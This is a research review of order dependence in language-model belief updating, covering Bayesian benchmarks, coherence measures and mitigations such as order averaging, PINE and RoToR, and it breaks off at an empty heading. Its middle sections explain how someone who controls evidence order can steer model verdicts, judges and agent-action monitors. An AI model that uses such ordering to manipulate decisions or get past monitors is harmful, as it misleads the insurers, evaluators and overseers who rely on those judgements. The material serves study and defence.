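Chlon and colleagues calculated the figures for symbols after mixing each prediction with 1% of a uniform guess, which prevents one overconfident mistake from producing an enormous loss. This mixing can add at most 0.0145 bits to the average, so it might account for much of the smallest values, but the raw scores could also be worse than the reported ones. For the lines, they used raw probabilities.

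After 256 observations, almost any sensible method, including reporting the observed frequency, gives nearly the same prediction as Bayes's rule, so the paper also looks at shorter series. After four two-valued symbols, the 7B model's prediction was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian one than to the observed frequency, which gives no chance to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet. Adding one to each count before dividing fixes this flaw, and the model's prediction was only 0.017 bits closer to the Bayesian one than to the result of this method. Adding one is itself the Bayesian answer under a flat prior, so these data can't distinguish the two. The predictions in this comparison are averages over many orders, so they show that the model's errors largely cancel out, but the averaging removes the order effects themselves.

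The team also looked for the counts inside the network. A linear formula could recover the number of heads and the number of flips from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B almost perfectly. When the team copied a small learned part of the activations from one prompt into another with different counts, the prediction moved 85 to 88% of the way towards that of the first prompt. Copying random parts of the same size had no such effect. The copied activations came from layers near the end of the network, though, so they may have carried a nearly finished prediction instead of the counts. This would fit the proposal by Li, Wu and colleagues that models don't use a stored count to decide how firmly to hold a belief.

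### The cost of order on real questions

Natural questions usually have no exact Bayesian answer, so Chlon and colleagues used the correct answer instead and could measure only how much order dependence added to the loss. They took 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, put eight worked examples before each, and ran Qwen2.5-7B with the examples in 16 random orders. Averaging the 16 predictions reduced the loss by 0.0023 nats, from 0.7235 to 0.7212, which raises the typical probability of the correct answer from 0.485 to 0.486. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across orders. The averaged prediction got 359 questions wrong, and the model ranked the correct answer first in at least one order for only 40 of them.

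The worked examples in this test are about other questions and mostly show the model the format, so there is little reason for their order to affect the answer. In a comparable test with school mathematics questions, using eight orders reduced the loss by more, 0.048 nats, but again did not improve accuracy.

Evidence-based question answering is closer to the situation where order matters most. The experiment used 3,059 questions from five collections, with 3 to 60 evidence passages per question, and rearranged the passages within limits that roughly preserve the retrieval order. Averaging gained 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B.

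Qwen's gain is about 45 times the MMLU gain. Averaging raises its typical probability for each token in the answer by 11%, compared with 1% for Llama, so its typical probability for a five-token answer rises by about 68%. Two models of similar size thus differ more than tenfold in how much they lose by depending on order, even on the same material. The small MMLU gain is a poor guide to how a model handles documents relevant to the question.

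The paper's simplified calculation for two-valued symbols, such as coin flips, predicts that the spread between orders shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the series' length. With passages of evidence, the spread instead grew with their number in both models. Another passage may contradict all the previous ones, whereas one more coin flip barely affects a long series.

### What a small average can hide

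A model can have a low average loss and still show very large order effects in a few cases. For example, a model might give exactly the right credence in 49 cases out of 50. In the remaining case the correct credence is 0.5, but the model gives 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. Its average loss is 0.015 bits, within the range that Chlon and colleagues report for symbols. That loss is trivial for data compression, but the verdict in the fiftieth case depends entirely on which document came first. Chlon and colleagues say that their results don't mean that all order effects are harmless, and they present the passage experiment as an audit of predictions, not a recommendation to deploy anything. A low average loss also gives no protection against someone who can choose the order and look for the exceptional cases.

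Small losses also add up over a long series. A model that lost 0.011 bits at each of 100 steps would lose 1.1 bits in total, and would typically give the whole series less than half the probability that a Bayesian gives it. The drug company in the first example needs 50 generated patients that behave correctly as a group, and predicting one patient at a time well doesn't ensure that. The two sets of results can therefore both be true. Falck and colleagues showed that models from 2023 were unreliable when they predicted from their own output, and Chlon and colleagues showed that two later models predict simple random symbols well when the data are real.

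Neither result is much evidence about arguments in prose. The excess loss was already higher for two-input lines, at about a third of a bit, than for symbols, at hundredths of a bit, although the lines had fewer observations. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) finds a similar pattern in open models, which solve the easiest tasks but need far more examples than necessary on harder ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models that answer without reasoning. In its two tasks, 20Q and ProteinWorld, a model chooses experiments to identify a hidden answer. By the end, the models' probability for the true answer averaged more than 30 percentage points below that of a reference procedure. The paper reports that such models neither keep their probabilities consistent nor reliably compute simple updates.

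Gupta and colleagues are more favourable, attributing most of the errors in their coin experiments to poor starting beliefs and saying that the updates broadly follow Bayes's rule. A bad prior wouldn't cause an order effect, since Bayesian updating on the same evidence gives the same result in any order, whatever the prior. So a bad prior can't be the whole explanation if the same flips lead to different predictions when they are presented differently, which is what BayesBench tested.

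### The same flips in one message or a hundred

BayesBench, the turn-by-turn evaluation by Samanta and colleagues, tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on series of 100 flips from coins that landed heads 25, 50 or 75% of the time. It compared each model's probability of heads with the Bayesian value as the flips accumulated. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the three coins better but frequently overshot, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 that the evidence didn't support.

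BayesBench varied whether the flips came in one message or in separate turns, with a scripted "Noted." from the model in between. It didn't shuffle the flips, so it doesn't test order effects. The gap between the two formats was largest for Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives that model's average distance from the Bayesian prediction, in percentage points, for different numbers of flips per message.

| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
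|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Bayes | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

The prompt also stated the total numbers of heads and tails before each question. A Bayesian needs only these totals, so the model could have ignored the rest of the conversation, yet its error changed by as much as 11 points depending on the format of the evidence. This is path dependence without any change in the order of the evidence. The gap between formats was smaller in the larger models, but they still overshot.

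In a second task, the models read 50 ratings by an unknown user, identified which of four types the user belonged to and predicted how that user would rate another item. The predicted rating should be the average of what each type would give, weighted by the credence in that type. Samanta and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each answer and the Bayesian one on a scale from 0 to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the answer about the user's type got closer to the Bayesian one, with the distance falling from 61 to 45, but the predicted rating got further away, with the distance rising from 28 to 53. Some distance is unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation had more detailed information about each type than the models did, but that was equally true for all the models, so it can't easily explain why the predicted rating got worse.

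The models' own replies may also affect later judgements. On personal disputes from an internet forum, models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they had been advising the poster than when they had received the facts with neutral acknowledgements. The gap was largest early on, and it narrowed for the larger models as more evidence arrived. The replies may not be the only cause, because another model had rewritten the facts as chat messages in the advising condition.

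### Whether a model's own numbers fit together

For a claim in prose, nobody knows the correct likelihoods, so an exact Bayesian answer isn't available. Researchers can still test whether a model's posterior agrees with its own prior and likelihoods. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) developed the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to measure this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They obtain the prior, likelihoods and posterior for two competing claims in separate conversations, so that no answer can influence another. The coefficient measures how well the change in log-odds from prior to posterior agrees with the log-likelihood ratio across many cases.

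Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters. The coefficient's link to the number of training steps was not statistically significant. Imran and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable models update more consistently with Bayes's rule. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, which ignores scale, so a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still get a perfect score. A high score also doesn't rule out order effects, as Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors illustrate.

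The separate conversations avoid the question-order effect that *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* found. That effect was larger in the two models tested than in people, but both models came close to the Bayesian posterior on average.

Coherence also does not guarantee accuracy. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence, using a measure of internal consistency they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation with the model's own probabilities, so Chen and colleagues infer that those probabilities describe the world badly.

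In the example of the copied newspaper report, a model that wrongly treats the copy as independent evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4, reaches a credence of 0.94 if it follows Bayes's rule exactly. A model that makes the same mistake but gives the second item half its weight reaches 0.89, which is closer to the correct 0.80. Underweighting the second item would also produce an order effect on two findings that really are independent, so removing it without correcting the likelihoods could make a model more coherent but less accurate.

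## How someone who controls the order can exploit it

If the order of the evidence affects a model's conclusion, whoever chooses the order has some control over the conclusion. The measure of that control is the difference between the highest and lowest credences the model can reach when the same true evidence is reordered. An experimenter who shuffles the evidence sees the typical effect of order, but someone who wants a particular conclusion can choose the order that favours it most.

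### When the range covers a threshold

In the warehouse example, a reasoner that gives the first finding half its weight reaches a credence of 0.40 that the fire was deliberate if the petrol comes first, and 0.70 if the alarm log does. Suppose an insurer refuses a claim whenever the model's credence that the owner set the fire is above 0.50. The owner can get the claim paid by putting the petrol first, and an investigator can get it refused by putting the log first. Both submit the same two true findings, so a fact-checker would find no errors in either file.

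If the insurer required a credence of 0.80 before refusing, the order would make no difference, because neither arrangement produces a credence that high. An arranger can choose the verdict only when the threshold lies within the range of credences that different orders produce. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of cases where the arranger could do this would equal the average width of that range, so an average width of 0.30 would let the arranger choose the verdict in 30% of cases, and one of 0.02 in 2%.

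The arranger has more scope to shift the judgement when there are more items. For example, four findings worth +6, +3, −3 and −6 decibans cancel out and should leave even odds unchanged. If the position factors rise from 0.25 to 1 in equal steps, arranging the findings from least to most favourable gives +5.25 decibans, a credence of 0.77, and the reverse order gives 0.23. A random order would typically miss the correct answer by about 3 decibans.

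Tests on a few random orders tend to understate the range of answers that reordering can produce, because six random orders of six findings have less than a 1% chance of including the most extreme one. Searching many orders can overstate the range, because the highest and lowest of many noisy answers lie far apart even when order has no effect. A researcher who searches for the extreme orders should therefore run them again and calculate the range from the new answers.

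### Selling one claim at two prices

A trader could turn the range into money without knowing anything about the fire. Suppose a contract pays 1 if the fire was deliberate and nothing otherwise, and the model's owner lets copies of the model buy and sell it at a price equal to their credence. One copy reads the petrol first and quotes 0.40, and another reads the log first and quotes 0.70. The trader buys from the first and sells to the second, which yields 0.30 immediately. The later payments cancel, because if the fire was deliberate the trader collects 1 from one copy and pays 1 to the other. The owner's side of the two trades looks like this:

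| | Fire was deliberate | Fire was not deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that sold at 0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Copy that bought at 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Owner of both copies | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The loss is certain only if one owner holds both bets. If two firms ran the copies, the trader would still make 0.30, but each firm would have an ordinary bet that it might win. People with different opinions often trade this way, and both sides can be rational. The two copies have no such justification for disagreeing, because they have the same weights and the same evidence.

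The owner must also honour the prices, and the gap must be larger than the costs. If each copy sold at 0.05 above its credence and bought at 0.05 below it, the trader would pay 0.45, receive 0.65 and keep 0.20. With a margin of 0.15 each way, the trader would make nothing. Noise between runs makes the gain uncertain if the trader has to commit before seeing the quotes. A trader who sees both quotes first can profit from any large enough gap, whether or not order caused it, so a profit on a single pair of quotes doesn't prove an order effect.

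### One reasoner at two times

Philosophers have long used Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, to argue for the rules of probability. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose credences break the probability axioms is open to one. David Lewis extended this reasoning to learning in a 1972 course handout, and Paul Teller published the argument (Lewis, *Why conditionalize?*, 2010). It shows that a bookmaker who offers bets at different times can guarantee a loss for anyone who follows an updating rule other than conditionalization. Such a set of bets is called a diachronic Dutch book.

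Suppose a reasoner thinks that investigators have an even chance of finding petrol, and that a deliberate fire would be 0.80 likely if they did. The reasoner's rule, however, will raise the credence only to 0.70 when the petrol turns up. The bookmaker proceeds in three steps:

1. Before the search, the bookmaker sells the reasoner a bet on a deliberate fire for 0.80. It pays 1 if the fire was deliberate, and the bookmaker refunds the price if nobody finds petrol.
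2. The bookmaker also sells, for 0.05, a bet that pays 0.10 if investigators find petrol.
3. If they do find petrol, the bookmaker buys back the first bet at the reasoner's new price of 0.70.

Every price is fair by the reasoner's credences at the time. If investigators find petrol, the reasoner loses 0.10 on the first bet and makes 0.05 on the second. If they don't, the first bet costs nothing and the reasoner loses 0.05 on the second. Either way, the reasoner loses 0.05 overall.

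The bookmaker has to know in advance how the reasoner will update. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that only someone who follows a rule specified beforehand is vulnerable, not someone who just chooses new credences once the evidence is in. People can deny having such a rule, but a language model with fixed weights has one, and a trader with access to a copy can discover it. The trader would still need the model's conditional credences before the search, and those may be inconsistent with each other. The two-copy argument is simpler because it needs only two prices for the same contract at the same time.

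A trader can also exploit drift, the predictable movement of a credence that the martingale property rules out. Suppose the model's price is 0.60 now and, after the next document, will be 0.80 or 0.50 with equal probability. Buying now and selling later gains 0.20 or loses 0.10, for an average gain of 0.05. Over 100 independent claims, the total gain would average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so an overall loss would be very unlikely but possible. This average profit doesn't prove that the model is incoherent, because a trader who knows more about fires could also profit on average from a perfect Bayesian with a poor prior.

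Drift and order effects can also occur separately. The rule in the last section that moves halfway towards each new coin flip has no drift on average under its own probabilities, but two copies of it would together lose 0.25 if they were given the same labelled head and tail in opposite orders.

Philosophers disagree about how much diachronic Dutch books prove. Bas van Fraassen used one to defend the martingale property as a principle of rationality, which he called Reflection. But someone about to get drunk can expect to be overconfident tonight without having any reason to be overconfident now. Maher, in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the Dutch book argument for Reflection fallacious, although he accepts that deliberately changing one's opinions in a way that violates the principle is irrational under suitable conditions. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses whether such counterexamples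 justify rejecting the whole family of arguments, including Lewis's, and criticises one proposed test for separating the good ones from the bad. The two-copy argument avoids most of this dispute because nobody's opinion changes between the two bets.

There is still the more practical objection that a Dutch book shows an inconsistency but not necessarily a loss. Clever bookmakers are rare, and an owner who meets one can refuse to trade. Many philosophers therefore treat the bets as a dramatic way to show that someone values the same thing at two prices.

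Exploiting a single verdict is more realistic, because the person arranging the evidence needs neither a second copy nor a bet. Suppose the warehouse claim is for 100,000, and paying it wrongly would cost the insurer as much as refusing it wrongly. The correct credence in a deliberate fire is 0.571, so the expected loss is about 57,000 from paying and 43,000 from refusing. If the owner gets the claim paid by putting the petrol evidence first, the owner gains 100,000, which is a strong incentive to try, and the insurer loses about 14,000 on average, which it might never notice in its accounts.

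### Who decides the order

The parties to a dispute often choose the order of their own evidence, by numbering exhibits or uploading files one after another. In software where a model approves or blocks actions that another program proposes, whoever submits a request can usually arrange its supporting evidence. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested seven models on 98 proposed actions and found that reordering the same evidence changed the decisions of six models on 17 to 91% of the actions, and those of the most stable model on 7%. They sampled orders rather than searching for the most effective one, so a deliberately chosen order could have a larger effect.

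In other systems nobody chooses the order of the evidence directly, but people can still influence it. A search tool ranks documents, and publishers compete to rank highly. An agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, reads results in the order they arrive, so a slow tool's results may come last. Someone writing a long report can put an awkward qualification in the middle, where some models are more likely to miss it.

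A user who presents evidence in stages can also ask for a judgement before presenting all of it. When Bessis and colleagues gave GPT models criminal cases, asking for an extra rating halfway through increased the order effect, so a user who also chooses when to ask may have more influence than one who controls only the order.

An ideal reader would ignore the order if the owner would have chosen the same one whether or not the fire was deliberate.

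### What chosen orders have achieved

The clearest test of deliberately harmful orders used worked examples instead of evidence. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B two to six examples of a task and scored its answers by how closely their wording matched a reference answer. They tested 100 items from each of two tasks, holding a conversation and explaining why something happened. They counted an attack on an item as successful if the worst order scored at least 50% below the average over all orders. The worst order succeeded on more than half the items in one task and more than 80% in the other. A small network trained to propose bad orders came close to these rates without trying every order.

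Adding examples generally improved the average score but could make the worst one lower, which fits the idea that more items give an arranger more choice. These scores don't translate into credences, because an answer can lose half its word overlap with the reference answer and still make the same claim. With six examples, the worst score is the lowest from 720 possible orders, so it would be well below average even if each order changed the wording more or less at random. Someone searching every order for the worst one would also need the reference answer. The experiment used Llama 3, which dates from 2024, and doesn't show how newer models would respond.

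*Stable-RAG* (2026) put the top five retrieved documents for each question into all 120 possible orders and found that different orders could lead to different final answers. In the model's deeper layers, the internal states clustered by the answer the model went on to give. With only five documents, anyone with access to the model could test every order and look for one that produces the answer they want.

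The content of the documents can matter much more than their order. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) gave models a helpful document and a deliberately misleading one about health questions. Adding the helpful document raised the rate of correct answers from 7.4% to 41.1% when it came first and 48.8% when it came last. The 95% intervals for the two orders overlap, so the order may have made little difference. Someone who kept the helpful document out of the search results would therefore reduce correct answers far more than someone who could only move it.

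In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) selected and arranged authentic images from videos, with captions faithful to each image, so that together they suggested something false. Six commercial models accepted the false claim in 61.9% of cases on average, and six open-weight models in 68.7%. When the models saw frames from the whole video in chronological order, the rates were 7.6% and 9.0%. Shuffling those frames changed the averages by only +0.3 and −0.6 percentage points.

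A random shuffle can't show what a carefully chosen order would do, and the misleading sequences combined selection with ordering. Still, the evidence points mainly to selection as the cause. The range across orders excludes selection because it assumes that the model receives all the evidence, but someone who can reorder a file may also be able to leave things out.

### Judges that compare two submissions

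Companies and researchers often use a model to decide which of two answers is better, and the model may favour whichever comes first or whichever comes second. This position bias concerns candidate answers rather than evidence, but anyone who chooses the order can still exploit it. For example, a developer could put its own product's answer in the favoured position to improve its chances of winning a comparison.

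Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often judges changed their verdicts when the two answers in each of 439 pairs were swapped, and subtracted how often they changed them when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026. Eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, all had a clear position bias, of up to 24 verdicts per 100, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. These models cost far less than ordinary judges, so their use could bring back position bias after it had nearly disappeared.

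Across most of the biases that Lukassen and colleagues tested in typed decision models, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Someone who controls the order therefore has the best chance of changing a verdict when the model is unsure of it.

A larger comparison found stronger order effects in some recent judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models with every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 0.5. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Two recent models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.083 and 0.094. If there are no ties, a distance of 0.083 means that the judge picked the same slot in both orders for at least 17% of pairs, because each 1% of such pairs moves the share by at most 0.005. That is well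 above the 6% that Lukassen and colleagues found, although the models and questions were different.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias above 0.10 and very high agreement between repeated runs. Norman and colleagues take this as a warning that a reproducible judge may not be a valid one. A bias that appears in every run is also easier for someone who controls the order to exploit.

### What the arranger has to know and control

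Choosing the order helps only if the arranger knows whether the model gives more weight to early or late evidence. An owner who puts the petrol evidence first to get a judgement of 0.40 from a model with a recency bias would get 0.70 from one with an equally strong primacy bias. An owner with no idea which bias the model has would do no better than choosing the order at random.

The favoured position varies between models. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen judges leaned slightly towards the second answer and a Nemotron judge strongly towards the first. It can also change with the task for a single model, as the table shows for three models. GPT-4o-mini compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026) and pairs of answers to 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested other models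 on preference pairs and on factual questions with ten options.

| Model | Material | Favoured position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | Second | Chose the second slot in both orders for 273 pairs, the first for 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Answers to 29 questions | First | Mostly preferred the first answer on 21 questions |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Preference pairs (Emerton) | Second | 93% correct with the right answer second, 39% with it first |
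| DeepSeek-V3 | Chemistry, ten options | First | 57% correct with the right answer first, 37% with it last |
| GPT-4o | Preference pairs (Emerton) | First | 84% correct with the right answer first, 70% with it second |
| GPT-4o | Preference pairs (Truthy) | Second | 76% correct with the right answer second, 69% with it first |

The GPT-4o differences are fairly small and may be partly noise, but the DeepSeek-V3 differences are large. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was much steadier on facts, and its accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point between the first and last positions. With conflicting documents, too, *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the effect of order varied considerably across models and kinds of conflict, and was generally smaller in reasoning models.

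Someone who controls the order of evidence can't rely on a general rule such as "put the best point last". Testing the same model on similar material would help, and anyone can do that with an open model or a public service. But a company may add instructions and other material that the tester can't see, so the measured bias may differ from the bias in the company's system.

The arranger also needs control over more than one side's evidence. Swapping the petrol report with the alarm log moves the recency reasoner by 5.4 decibans because the two findings conflict. If the investigator could rearrange only findings against the owner, say one of 6 decibans and one of 3, the same position factors would give a difference of 1.5. Deciding which side goes last therefore has much more effect than reordering one's own evidence. That advantage can disappear if the other side adds a late reply or the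 software sorts the documents before the model reads them.

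## Ways to reduce order dependence, and what they cost

A program can sort the items of evidence alphabetically before the model reads them. This takes almost no computation and makes the answer the same for every order of submission, but it doesn't make the answer right. In the warehouse case, the alarm log would always precede the petrol report, so a reasoner that gives the first of two items half its proper weight would put the probability of a deliberate fire at 0.70 instead of the correct 0.571. Someone who knew about the sorting could also choose a document's opening words to control its position. A good correction has to even out the weights of the items as well as stabilise the answer.

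### Averaging over several orders

Order averaging means asking the same question in k separate conversations, each with the evidence in a different order, and averaging the k credences. The warehouse reasoner gives a credence of 0.40 with the petrol first and 0.70 with the log first, so the average is 0.55. Some error remains because each order underweights one of the two findings. Each finding gets half its weight in one order and all of it in the other, so on average it gets three quarters.

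The error is small here only because the two findings nearly cancel. Suppose four findings all point to a deliberate fire and total 18 decibans, and the position factors rise from 0.25 to 1 in equal steps. Averaging the log-odds over all orders gives 11.25 decibans, or odds of 13:1 instead of 63:1. Dividing by the average factor would correct this, but that requires first measuring the factors on cases with known answers.

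Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds usually give similar results, except when one run is extreme. Credences of 0.50 and 0.999 have a mean of 0.75, while their mean log-odds correspond to 0.97, so a single overconfident run can dominate the log-odds average. *Bits or permutations?* compared the two methods and a majority vote on multiple-choice questions, using two small Qwen3 models at several levels of numerical precision. No method was clearly more accurate than the others. When the options were reordered again, answers changed least often with averaging the logarithms and tended to change more often with voting, which ignores how confident each run was.

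The choice of orders matters as much as their number. Using an order and its reverse cancels any bias that changes linearly with position, because an item early in one order is equally late in the other. It doesn't cancel a U-shaped bias. If items in four positions are weighted by factors of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, reversing the list leaves each item's weight unchanged, so the outer items still count twice as much as the inner ones. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts every item in every position once, which cancels both kinds of bias.

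However, rotation keeps most neighbours together, so B still directly follows A in three of the four orders. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB also put each item in each position once, but in these every item directly follows every other item exactly once.

The Qwen3 experiment rotated answer options rather than evidence. Averaging over four rotations raised accuracy by 5.3 points in the smaller model and 3.8 in the larger, while using just two raised it by 3.5 and 3.2. Averaging also reduced overconfidence. With a single order, the larger model gave its answers an average probability of 91% but was right 67% of the time. After averaging, these figures were 80% and 71%. But averaging over four rotations of the reversed list instead still changed the chosen option on 19% of questions in the smaller model and 15% in the larger. Much of the benefit probably came from cancelling the models'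 preferences for particular answer letters, which have no counterpart in evidence. Chlon and colleagues tested evidence passages and measured gains that differed more than tenfold between two models.

If the answers under single, randomly chosen orders have a standard deviation of s decibans, the average over k orders has a standard error of about s/√k. A short pilot can estimate s, and the distance from the average to the decision threshold then determines how many orders are needed. If s is 2 and the average is 4 decibans from the threshold, one order is enough to put it two standard errors away. If the average is only 1 deciban away, the same margin takes 16 orders, and it may be more sensible to report that the case is close.

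Every order costs another full reading. Stored intermediate results save little, because they remain valid only up to the first item that has moved.

Averaging over orders is wrong when the order carries information. If a prompt contains "use 0.8 for the van" and then the correction "use 0.3 for the van", swapping the lines makes 0.8 the latest value, and averaging the two results gives about 0.55, which neither line supports. Shuffling can also make a phrase such as "the report above" refer to the wrong report. The remedy is to state each item's date and role in its text before shuffling, and to leave anything that still depends on its position where it was.

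### Scoring each item separately

In separate scoring, the user opens a new conversation for each item of evidence and asks the model how probable that item would be if the claim were true and if it were false. A program takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each item and adds up the results. The order of the evidence can't affect the total, because no prompt contains two items and addition gives the same result in any order. The model reads each item only once, so for long files this often takes less computation than order averaging.

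The drawback is that the sum treats the items as independent. Suppose the claim is that the owner set the fire, and two witnesses each say they saw the owner at the warehouse. The light was equally likely to be good or bad. In good light, a witness names the owner with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. In bad light, anyone looks like the owner, so the probability is 0.7 either way. One report therefore has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, a Bayes factor of 2.

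Separate scoring multiplies the two factors and gets 4, but the witnesses stood in the same light, so their reports are not independent. The probability that both name the owner is (0.81 + 0.49)/2 = 0.65 if the claim is true and (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25 if it is false, so the correct factor for the pair is 2.6. Starting from even odds, the credence should be 0.72, but separate scoring gives 0.80. With ten such witnesses, separate scoring gives odds of 1,024:1, when the correct odds are about 13:1.

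Scoring items together when they share a source avoids treating them as independent evidence, but the order of items within each group can then affect the score. Asking the model for each item's likelihood given all the earlier ones would follow Bayes's rule exactly, but it puts the earlier items back into the prompt, where their order can affect the answer.

Small errors also accumulate. If a model misjudges each of 20 items by 1 deciban in the same direction, the final odds are wrong by a factor of 100. This is a danger if models' probabilities describe the world badly, as Chen, Jörke and colleagues inferred. In the biology experiment by Igoe and colleagues, separate judgements added up almost exactly in GPT-5.6 Sol but not in Qwen3 without a reasoning trace, so switching to separate scoring would change some models' conclusions much more than others'.

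### Changing how the network reads

Anyone with access to a model's weights can alter the two parts of the network that carry order, the position numbers and the causal mask. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced set-based prompting, which does this without retraining. Suppose the instructions occupy positions 1 to 10, the petrol report has six tokens and the alarm log has four. Set-based prompting numbers the report 11 to 16 and the log 11 to 14, and starts the question at 17. It also changes the mask so that the report and the log can't attend to each other, but the question can attend to both.

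Attention computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Order could affect the output only through the position numbers and the attention mask. Neither now changes when the two findings swap places, so the output is the same apart from rounding.

In a multiple-choice test, changing only the attention mask reduced the variation between orders much more than changing only the position numbers, though the amount varied between models. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that, with both changes, accuracy mostly stayed within the range ordinary prompts produced across different orders. When compared with ordinary prompts in all 24 orders of four options, Llama 2 models with both changes did at least about as well as in a typical order, while Llama 3 did as badly as in its worst order.

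The losses are much larger with many documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, proposed position-invariant inference (PINE), which lets documents attend to one another in both directions. When a document's tokens attend to the other documents, PINE treats that document as the last one and orders the others by their relevance to it, with the most relevant nearest. The network recomputes this order in every layer and attention head.

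*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) replaces those changing arrangements with one fixed order, such as alphabetical, and rotates it for each document so that the document being processed comes last. If the fixed order is A, B, C, D, then the order for B's tokens is C, D, A, B. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions whose answer is in one document of the set, with ranges across different positions of that document.

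| Method | 10 documents (% correct) | 20 documents (% correct) | 30 documents (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 50.2–54.7 | 51.0–54.8 | 51.5–55.6 |
| Set-based prompting | 42.5 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| PINE | 58.6–59.0 | 55.5–56.2 | 53.7–54.8 |
| RoToR, alphabetical | 61.4–61.6 | 59.6–61.4 | 59.0–59.5 |

Document order has no effect on set-based prompting here, but the method is nearly useless with 30 documents. The model can't relate the documents to each other as it processes them, and when it processes the question it has to attend to 30 tokens with the same position number, which never happened in training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had already found that processing documents in a few parallel groups could work better than processing them all in parallel, though this gives up full invariance to order.

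PINE and RoToR should also give one number per column, but they don't. PINE ranks documents by scores that are often too close for 16-bit numbers to distinguish. Yoon and colleagues found an average of only 17.3 distinct scores among 30 documents, and the original order can decide the ties. RoToR had no ties, so its remaining variation must have another cause, perhaps rounding elsewhere in the calculation.

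RoToR has the same weakness as alphabetical sorting. The documents are always in the fixed order relative to the question, so a document's position still matters but now depends on its wording. Reversing the alphabetical order lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points with 30 documents.

The benefit of PINE depends on the task. When Llama-3-70B judged pairs of answers to reasoning problems, PINE raised its accuracy from 78.9% to 87.6%. The 8B model reached 73.4% with PINE and 69.0% with averaging over orders. In question answering with the 70B model, PINE scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary reading with 10 documents, but 2.0 points lower with 20. Wang and colleagues report that PINE took about twice as long as ordinary reading for the answer pairs and eight times as long for the 20 documents. With 30 documents, RoToR took 43% less time than PINE.

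Order invariance can also lower accuracy when the order of the documents is informative. With 30 documents, Qwen1.5-7B answered 73.1% of questions correctly under ordinary processing when the right document came first, and 52.5 to 58.6% when it came later. RoToR scored 57.0 to 62.8%. If a search engine usually puts the right document first, the order-sensitive model may do better.

Some inputs mix items that can be reordered with items that can't, such as the option "none of the above". For these, Yoon and colleagues ran both the ordinary model and the invariant one, RoToR, and took the more confident answer, after adding a bonus to the ordinary model's confidence. On MMLU, this restored the accuracy that RoToR alone had lost but did little to reduce order dependence. Average accuracy over reordered options was 65.7%, compared with 65.5% for the ordinary model, and it varied with the order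 almost as much.

Later work builds the same changes into a model and trains it to use them. *Set-LLM* (2025) replaces the usual position encoding and causal mask with versions that preserve order only within each item. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies shared position numbers and blocked attention to units of text and images. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) keeps candidate actions from attending to each other, and *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) does something similar for recommended products, so that each gets the same score wherever it appears in the list. Blocking attention suits evidence less well than it suits candidates that the model can assess one by one, because one finding often changes the meaning of another.

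### Training for stable answers

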